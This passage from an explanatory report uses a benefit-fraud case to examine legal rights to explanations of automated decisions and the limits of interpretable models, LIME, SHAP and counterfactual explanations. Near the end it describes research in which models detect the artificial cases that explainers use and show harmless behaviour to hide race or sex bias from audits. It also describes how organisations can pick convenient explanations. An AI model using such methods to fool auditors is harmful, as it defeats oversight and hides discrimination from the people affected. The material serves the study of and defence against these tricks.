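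A deployer could reasonably argue that Article 86 does not apply yet, for two reasons. First, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. Second, the exemption for older systems limits the application of "this Regulation", not just of the delayed sections, and every system now in use went into service before December 2027. But the legislators named the delayed sections precisely and could easily have added Article 86. The literal reading, under which Article 86 already applies, seems slightly stronger on the first point, but the exemption for older systems is a serious obstacle to it. An agency can avoid a dispute by answering requests as though the right already applied.

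Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right comes first where both could apply. Article 86 would then matter most in cases like Ana's, where a person took part in the decision. BEUC also wants deployers to volunteer explanations detailed enough to reveal biased data or a lack of proper oversight, which goes further than Article 86 does. It bases its case largely on Dun & Bradstreet, arguing that "meaningful" should mean the same thing in both laws.

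### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The UK now generally allows fully automated significant decisions, which the EU bans unless an exception applies. It restricts them if they use sensitive information, such as health data, or if the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance.

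An organisation that makes such decisions must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of these safeguards requires a human to review a decision before it takes effect. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

The new articles call a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In March 2026, the regulator published draft guidance on what that means, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the person involved to:

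- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these tests for every decision. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked. The reviewer also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

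In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has often been late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. Ana's reviewer does well on some of the tests, since he acts before the refusal and can release her claim with a button. He does badly on the last test because he sees a score and three contributions but not the records behind them. Forty flags a day also make it doubtful that he has real discretion, even if his job description gives him that authority.

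The draft leaves out some automatic outcomes. If a person sets a simple rule and a computer only applies it, the ICO says the person made the decision, as when a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. This makes sense for payment cards but is harder to defend for benefits, where a fixed earnings rule would also have got Ana's March pay wrong. The draft does give an automated assessment of benefit entitlement as an example of a solely automated decision, but that assessment relies on profiling.

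These tests are the regulator's draft interpretation of the law, and a court could interpret the articles differently. A statutory code of practice, which the ICO has promised to write, would carry more weight.

### Canada

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it, so its main duties apply whether or not a person takes part in the decision. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four levels, according to how badly its decisions could affect people's rights, health or economic interests and how easily the department could reverse the harm.

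The 2019 version set these requirements:

| Level | Expected impact | Public notice | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | General explanation of common results, for instance on a web page | System may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; short-term and likely reversible | Plain-language notice on the service's website | On request, after a refusal | System may decide alone |
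| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Published account of how the system works, its training data and any reviews | With every refusal | Person must intervene at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent | As for level III | With every refusal | As for level III |

The Treasury Board has since amended the details. In 2023 it specified what an explanation should contain, including the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors that justify the decision. That list covers both causes and reasons, so Ana would learn about the model's part in her refusal and the income rule from the same letter.

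How much she received would depend on the level. A housing benefit might plausibly be at level II, because the department can pay arrears, or at level III, because an eviction is hard to undo. Under the 2019 scheme, the difference between those levels determined whether a person had to make the final decision and whether Ana had to ask for her explanation. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has some room to choose answers that lead to lighter requirements. The directive is also an internal government policy, so it doesn't bind provinces or private companies, and people can't simply sue under it as they could under a statute.

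The courts set a separate minimum. In *Vavilov* (2019), a case about a cancelled citizenship certificate, the Supreme Court of Canada restated how judges review official decisions. When a decision has severe consequences for a person, the reasons must reflect the stakes. An official whose decision threatens someone's livelihood must show that they considered those consequences and explain why the law still supports the result. Judges review the reasoning the official gave and don't normally fill a basic gap with reasons of their own.

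*Vavilov* applies no matter who or what made the decision, though it does not mention models. An agency that refused Ana because of a score of 0.82 would have trouble defending the refusal under *Vavilov*, because a score is not a statement of reasons.

### The United States

American law deals with public bodies mainly through the Constitution, which forbids them to deprive people of property without due process. Courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property. What process is due depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man named George Eldridge lost his disability payments after officials reviewed his medical file. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

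- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Eldridge lost because disability payments didn't depend on financial need and the agency's decision rested largely on doctors' reports, which the Court thought fairly reliable. He had also been able to answer the agency's provisional findings in writing and could have a full hearing later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. Ana's housing benefit is closer to welfare, but she is applying for it rather than losing it, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same protection.

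The *Mathews* test makes an agency's error rate legally relevant. If a fraud model often makes errors about back pay, and one phone call to the claimant would reveal them, the case for requiring that call is strong. Adding another reviewer has little value under the test if reviewers rarely correct the model. The test applies whether or not an official signed the letter.

For private lenders, the most specific duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. The reasons must be specific, so saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender must disclose a factor that counted heavily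 even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it and to dispute mistakes in it.

These notices are required for both human and automated refusals, and neither law requires human review. Their weakness is that the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Ana would learn from such a notice that her changes of address mattered, but not how much or what would have changed the result. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires a fuller explanation.

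Rules on automated decisions in general are newer and less uniform. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. These requirements apply when a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, even if an official gives final approval. But the memorandum lets agencies waive these practices and gives individuals no right to enforce them.

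California's privacy agency took an approach closer to Europe's. Its regulations, completed in September 2025, cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. They gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. A business has to notify people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a human. The regulations don't apply if the decision involves a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

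### When the reviewer is only nominal

Article 22 of the GDPR, its British replacement and California's regulations share a weakness. Their strictest duties do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, and the organisation is the first to judge whether that is so. Ana's agency can point to a named official, a "release" button and a log showing that he pressed "confirm", but it would have all of these even if he had spent only eight seconds on her claim.

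Ana can't easily dispute it because she doesn't know a model was involved. If she found out and asked whether anyone had checked its output, the agency could reply that an official had made the decision, so the rules on automated decisions didn't apply. To test that answer, a regulator would need to know which records the official opened, how long he took and how often he had released claims. The ICO's draft calls for a record of the reviewer's involvement, but a record with only his name and the time would prove very little.

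Canada's directive and the AI Act require human involvement for serious decisions, so an organisation can appear to comply by appointing a nominal reviewer, much as Green warned. Rights to an explanation, such as those in Article 86 of the AI Act and the American credit notice rules, are harder to avoid because they don't depend on what the reviewer did.

An agency in the EU also takes a legal risk if its reviewer only signs off on automated decisions. If a court finds that the reviewer had no real influence, Article 22 applied from the start. Every refusal the reviewer confirmed would then have broken the ban on solely automated decisions, unless a law had authorised the agency to automate them.

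## Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

The law lets Ana Ruiz's agency choose its model, and the agency chose one made of several hundred decision trees, which nobody can follow. An interpretable model would have shown the causes of her score directly, without a second program to estimate them. With data like those in a benefit file, there is often very little difference in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models, though opaque models are usually defended as making fewer mistakes. An agency with enough claimants has to take even a small difference seriously.

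### What an interpretable model looks like

The agency could have scored claims by adding up points:

| Feature of the claim | Points | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings on the form and in the tax record differ | +3 | +3 |
| Two or more changes of address in a year | +2 | +2 |
| Bank account shared with another claimant | +1 | +1 |
| Earlier claims, all honest | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

A total of 2 points means an estimated 12% probability of fraud, 3 points mean 27%, 4 mean 50%, 5 mean 73% and 6 mean 88%. Ana's 5 points put her above the agency's 70% threshold, so this model flags her too. But her reviewer can see that she would have only 2 points if the earnings matched, so he knows which record to check first.

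A table like this is called a scoring system, and doctors use hundreds of them. People have long drawn them up by hand, but a program can also use past cases to choose the features and points. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that an official reads from the top until one applies. A small decision tree is similar, except that each answer determines the next question.

Additive models are more flexible. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

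score = f₁(earnings gap) + f₂(changes of address) + f₃(length of tenancy) + …

The agency can plot each curve and see, for instance, that a gap of 20 euros adds almost nothing, a gap of 500 adds a lot, and larger gaps add little more. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs, because two changes of address may mean something different at age 22 than at age 60.

### The case against opaque models

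The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should stop adding explanations to opaque models and use interpretable ones from the start. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, the secret program from the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

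- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however, because experts designed it by hand. A contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018 is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and opaque entries.

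She also argues that complicated models lose accuracy in practice. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge may also need to adjust a score for something the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not realise that.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would make organisations report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule would be easier to apply because nobody would have to settle what counts as equal performance. Organisations would still have to build an interpretable model before rejecting it.

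### Why a simple model is often nearly as good

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest error in that class.

Suppose the benefit agency tests five models on 10,000 old claims and sets the tolerance at half a percentage point:

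| Model | Claims it classifies correctly | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred trees | 91.0% | Yes |
| Neural network | 90.8% | Yes |
| Additive model | 90.7% | Yes |
| Points table | 90.5% | Yes |
| Earnings mismatch alone | 86.2% | No |

A test of this size has a margin of error of about 0.6 points for each figure, so the agency can't be confident that the top four differ.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes the work of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, now called FICO. Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

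*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a formal argument that the set of good models should often include simple ones. The argument treats every possible model as a point in space, with similar models close together. A large set of good models contains whole regions of complicated models. If every complicated model has a simple one close by, each large enough region must contain a simple model. A larger set should therefore hold more simple models.

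Noise in the data enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Of two borrowers with identical files, one may repay a loan while the other loses her job and defaults, and no model can tell them apart using those files. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead analysts to restrict themselves to simpler models, because complicated ones fit chance patterns in past cases and then do worse on new ones. Among those simpler models, a larger share perform about equally well. The researchers say such sets are often large for data from criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education.

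The argument makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one or show how to find it. The search can be very hard. Programs for building rule lists typically minimise the following sum:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of past cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so older programs took shortcuts and often produced long or inaccurate models. Newer programs can rule out most lists without testing them, and one found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Comparisons that use only a decision-tree program from 1984 may therefore underrate interpretable models.

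Models in the set can still disagree about individuals. Two models that are each right 91% of the time could disagree on as many as 18% of claims, if they never err on the same claim. One might flag Ana's claim while the other clears it. The agency can't justify the flag on grounds of accuracy, because it could have chosen the other model, which is just as accurate. It can also search the set for a model with other merits, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the set may include fairer ones.

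### What the comparisons show

Most evidence concerns tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns where each column has a defined meaning, such as monthly earnings. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. The alternatives included boosted trees, which combine many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. After 68,500 runs, the researchers found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

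In a larger test, an additive model ranked well but not at the top. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories. Ranks don't show how much better one model performed than another, but the spread of its results was comparable to that of the best models.

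The researchers also tested what happens when new cases differ from old ones, as they might for a benefits agency after a recession. They removed a region of the data from training, then compared how much accuracy their additive model and LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, lost on that region. The additive model lost less on 18 of 22 datasets, though two datasets account for most of its average advantage. All 22 involved predicting quantities, so the result may not carry over to fraud flags. The researchers were also testing their own model, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that this can bias comparisons.

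Neural networks have no consistent advantage over additive models either. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. The papers favoured the network for 27% of datasets and the additive model for 19%, rated them equal for 9%, and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Networks tended to do better with more cases and more inputs, though that advantage shrank over time. The median dataset had only 1,400 cases and 7 inputs, and most of the networks were small, so the review is weak evidence about a national agency with millions of records.

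Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, performed slightly better than the rest, and most of the others performed about equally well. An agency that wants an interpretable model can therefore choose the type its officials find easiest to read. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a single decision tree about five questions deep can often match boosted trees on tabular data.

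Credit scoring shows why the disagreement persists. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that large collections of decision trees became popular with lenders because they predicted better than traditional models such as logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. This is consistent with the FICO result, because a modern additive model can fit curved relationships that a fixed weight can't.

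An average can also hide a gap that falls on a few people. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, paired a rule list with an opaque model that predicted delinquency from a survey of children:

| Rule | Share of cases | Rule correct | Opaque model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
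| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Across all cases, the rules were about 1.1 points less accurate than the opaque model, but for the last group they were 19 points less accurate. Pan and colleagues would let users choose between the rule and the opaque model in each case. That preserves accuracy, but people with unusual files, who may most need to question the result, would then get no readable reason for it.

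The gap is much larger for images, speech and free text, where a single pixel or sound means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. She attributes this to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so better models can keep increasing accuracy. Some image networks compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a blue jay, and show which comparisons determined the answer. These networks have come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, but they are only partly interpretable because they still learn what counts as similar.

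Ana's agency could use an opaque model to read a scanned payslip, then score the claim with a points table. An official can check the model's reading against the payslip in seconds, even though he can't follow how the model recognised the digits.

### The price of one percentage point

For an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that 80% of the people they surveyed, mostly students, would accept a relative loss of accuracy of up to about 4% in exchange for a readable rule. If the agency's current model is right 91% of the time, that could mean 3,640 more mistakes a year. Respondents might have accepted a smaller loss if they had seen it as a number of people.

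An interpretable model can make up for extra mistakes if it helps people get more of them corrected. Suppose, for simplicity, that every mistake is a wrongful refusal and that appeals correct 5% of the opaque model's mistakes. The interpretable model would then need to reach 14.5% to leave the same number of people wrongly refused:

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 91% | 90% |
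| Wrongful refusals | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 450 (5%) | 1,450 (14.5%) |
| Still wrong | 8,550 | 8,550 |

Appeals are less likely to make up for the same one-point gap when both models are very accurate. If the opaque model were right 99% of the time and the interpretable one 98%, they would produce 1,000 and 2,000 wrongful refusals respectively. Appeals would have to correct 52.5% of the interpretable model's mistakes for it to leave no more uncorrected than the opaque model, which is implausible if most people don't appeal.

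Even the first target may favor the interpretable model too much. A late correction doesn't undo all the harm, and people don't appeal against payments they shouldn't have received. The agency could also put the March figure in Ana's letter whichever model it used, so the only corrections that should count in the interpretable model's favor are those that a proper statement of reasons wouldn't have produced.

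But if an official noticed the back-pay fault in a points table, and fixing it prevented two thousand wrongful refusals a year, that fix alone would make up for a one-point accuracy gap twice over. Rudin saw something similar when she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid. The algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on the same data, but readable models revealed faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

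None of the benchmarks measures these corrections. An agency would have to test both kinds of model on its own recent claims, count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments, and compare the difference between the models with what its appeals correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags a claim is 98% accurate.

### Readable models with bad data or trusting readers

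An interpretable model can be wrong for reasons that anyone can read. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole scoring system that rated people as higher risk for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Readers could at least see those criteria and object to them. The fault in Ana's table is harder to spot, because "earnings differ" sounds like a sensible warning sign and doesn't mention back pay.

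The table may not reveal faults in the training data. If investigators used to look harder at people who moved often, a model built on their findings will give points for moving. The table shows the two points but not that investigators had checked these people more closely. Amsterdam's interpretable model for detecting welfare fraud also turned out to be biased, so a readable model still needs to be tested for how it treats different groups.

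Readers may also trust a clear model too much. The curves that Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted sometimes bend sharply where no data support this, and an official could easily mistake such a bend for a discovery about claimants. Their model also has a term for every pair of inputs. With 20 inputs, it would have 20 curves and 190 surfaces. Few officials would check these, but the agency could still describe the model as interpretable.

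A points table avoids that problem but can look more authoritative than it is. An equally accurate table might give no points for changing address, so Ana's two points don't show that people who move are more likely to commit fraud. A reviewer who thinks they do may confirm her claim as fraud more confidently than if he had seen only a score of 0.82.

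## How post-hoc explanations are made and where they fail

Ana Ruiz's agency kept its several hundred decision trees, so a second program has to explain each score. Such programs usually feed altered versions of a claim to the model, record the scores, and summarise the pattern. Someone has to choose how to alter the claim and summarise the results, and those choices can change the main reason the program gives for a score, even when the model and the original claim stay the same.

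### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the opaque model with a much simpler one that only has to be right near a single case. Engineers call the simpler model a local surrogate. For Ana's claim, the program would:

1. make several thousand altered copies of the claim, for example with fewer moves or a smaller gap between her form and the tax record
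2. get the fraud model's score for each copy
3. give more weight to copies that closely resemble the real claim
4. find the weighted sum of a few inputs that best reproduces those scores

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the opaque model's score for an altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's score for the same copy. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of inputs. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real claim.

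The analyst chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the fraud score jumps once the earnings gap passes 500 euros and then stays level, and Ana's gap is 1,800 euros. A narrow neighbourhood around her claim would show that the gap has no effect and a wide one would show a large effect, and each result would be correct for the range it covers.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no weighted sum will be faithful to the model if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user that figure. Ana's reviewer saw only the three largest contributions and no measure of fit, so he couldn't tell whether the approximation was good.

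### Dividing a score between inputs

The feature attribution in Ana's file could have come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the score is the payout. The program adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages the results over every possible order. The credit for input i is

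φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the program uses only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

A model needs a value for every input, so the program can't simply leave one out. It fills the gap with the value from a reference case, or averages over many reference cases. Suppose a small fraud model scores claims from 0 to 100 on two inputs, A (the earnings gap) and B (changes of address). A claim with a gap of 1,800 euros and two moves scores 70. The agency could compare it with an unremarkable claim or with a borderline one:

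| Inputs taken from the claim | Rest from an unremarkable claim (no gap, no moves) | Rest from a borderline claim (300-euro gap, one move) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 |
| A only | 10 | 60 |
| B only | 30 | 40 |
| A and B | 70 | 70 |

Measured against the unremarkable claim, A adds nothing if it comes first (10 to 10) and 40 if it comes second (30 to 70), so it gets the average, 20. B adds 20 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so it gets 40. Measured against the borderline claim, A adds 20 or 30 and gets 25, while B adds 0 or 10 and gets 5.

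The main reason has changed from moving house to earnings, although the model and the claim are the same. Both attributions are correct. One explains why the claim scores higher than an unremarkable claim, and the other why it scores higher than a borderline one. A letter that attributes the score "mainly" to changes of address leaves out the comparison for which this is true.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same switch with invented data about two groups of people. The explanation gave nearly all the credit to one input when it compared a person with their own group, and to the other input when it compared them with everyone.

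Later work hasn't removed the need to choose a reference point. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in rows and columns rarely have a neutral one, and that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice hardly matters as long as the reference data resemble the data that developers used to build the model. That should reassure an agency that draws its references at random from past claims, but the agency still has to decide whether to compare Ana with all claimants or only with those it paid, and those groups may differ a great deal.

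Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it as much or more. The proof applies only after someone has decided how to fill in missing inputs. Exact calculation is slow because 20 inputs form more than a million combinations. Most general-purpose programs therefore use a sample of the combinations, which adds randomness to the results.

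### Searching for the nearest different result

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for a slightly different claim that gets a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives a formula for the search. The program looks for the altered claim x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real claim, y′ is the score the program is aiming for, and d measures how far the altered claim is from the real one. The program raises λ until it finds an altered claim that scores close enough to the target. The distance adds up the change in each input, after dividing it by a unit for that input.

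The choice of units can determine which explanation Ana gets. Suppose the analyst counts 300 euros of earnings, or one change of address, as one unit. Correcting her March earnings from 2,700 to 900 euros is then a change of six units, and removing both moves is a change of two. Taken at face value, her attribution table implies that either change would bring her score below 0.70, so the search would return the smaller one, removing the moves.

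*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests setting each input's unit by how widely the input varies, measured as the median distance from its median. This works for earnings. But most people don't move in a given year, so for the number of moves, that distance is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so somebody has to pick the unit by hand.

A search for a counterfactual explanation usually has many possible answers, and its random starting point may affect which one it finds. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a set of German loan applications with 20 inputs. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can often pick one that avoids a sensitive input. In an example where a model predicted law students' grades, the search changed the race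 of some black students to get a different prediction. This shows that race affected those predictions, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to change the prediction.

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than an attribution, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered claim and see whether the result changes.

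All three methods can explain a decision only in terms of the model's inputs. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis that seems to depend on age when the real cause is smoking, which the data don't record. The fraud model has no input for back pay, so the reviewer could not have learned from any explanation of the model that Ana's employer had paid three months' wages at once.

### Different reasons for the same score

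Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they often encountered such disagreements. They also applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models built on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, each described by seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these inputs ran in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse in credit data with 20 inputs. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

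Practitioners in the study also saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about resolving such conflicts, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unfair. Methods that use different reference cases or measure different quantities can't be expected to agree, so a disagreement is informative only if the settings match. This is sound advice for a developer, but someone who receives a single list of reasons doesn't know which quantity it measures, and the organisation that sent it could have sent a different list.

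Even with matched settings, the same method can give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times on the same cases, with a fresh sample of 100 reference cases each time. In one example, where a model confidently rated a loan applicant a bad risk, the main reasons in one run were the size of the loan, its length and the applicant's existing credit. Another run listed none of these among the main reasons, giving instead savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

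The researchers found this kind of instability across datasets and model types, even when the model was confident. On larger datasets, more of the disagreement came from rerunning the explanation than from retraining the model. Better sampling helped only partly. One technique, summarising the reference data as a few typical cases, made the runs more alike, but the resulting explanation could be far from the one the full data gave.

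Routine data preparation has a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting people's ages into bands without changing the model. The predicted category changed in at most 5.8% of cases. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, SHAP's attribution changed substantially while the category stayed the same. LIME's results varied so much between repeats that the effect of the bands was often no larger than the usual noise.

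These results from 2026 confirm the older finding and remove its easiest excuse, that researchers were comparing methods built for different purposes.

### What an attribution can't tell the reader

Even a stable attribution can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if the facts changed. The fraud model's score jumps when the earnings gap passes 500 euros. SHAP would give Ana's gap of 1,800 euros a large positive contribution, and she might conclude that halving it would lower her score. But her score would stay the same, because a gap of 900 euros is still above 500.

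Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attributions that add up to the difference between the score and the reference average and that treat inputs separately whenever the model does. SHAP has both properties. Suppose somebody uses such an attribution to judge how the model behaves near a case, for example whether the score rises or falls as earnings rise. If the model comes from a flexible enough class, such as neural networks, then

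specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both measured for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin already reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each. The proof works because SHAP's result also depends on what the model does at reference cases far from the claim. Two models can behave in opposite ways near Ana's claim and still have identical attributions if their behaviour elsewhere offsets the difference.

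A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case did much better on some of the tabular data. The experiments didn't include decision trees, so they are weaker evidence about the agency's model.

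*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about ranking inputs that carry overlapping information, such as the number of moves and the length of a tenancy. Equally accurate models may rely more on one or the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can change whenever the agency retrains, and a ranking that never changes will be wrong about some of the models. The agency can avoid this by leaving the two inputs unranked and telling Ana that her housing history counted, without saying which part counted more.

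Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. Their general-purpose version needs about 20,000 queries to find out whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, and its guarantee assumes that the output never jumps. The agency can answer Ana's question with a single query, by entering 900 euros for March and reading the new score.

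### When the explainer has something to hide

Filling in missing inputs can produce claims that no real person would make, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year tenancy. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that decided real cases purely by race or sex but switched to a harmless input when a case looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP rely on artificial cases, they described the harmless behaviour.

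| Data | Cases where LIME put the harmless input first | Cases where SHAP did |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates by community | 100% | 100% |
| German borrowers | 91% | 85% |

The models that hid their bias from SHAP gave the same answer as the openly biased ones in only 75% to 91% of real cases. The experiment also used the most extreme bias possible, so it shows that such deception can work, but not how common it is.

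Defences have since improved but are still incomplete. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. But the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that an unfair model can still pass as fair if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

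Bordt and colleagues argue that an organisation can produce explanations that suit its interests without cheating. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan, where the explanation could help the applicant challenge the bank. Because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, the bank can choose whichever method, settings and reference data produce the least troublesome explanation, and nobody can show that its choice was wrong.

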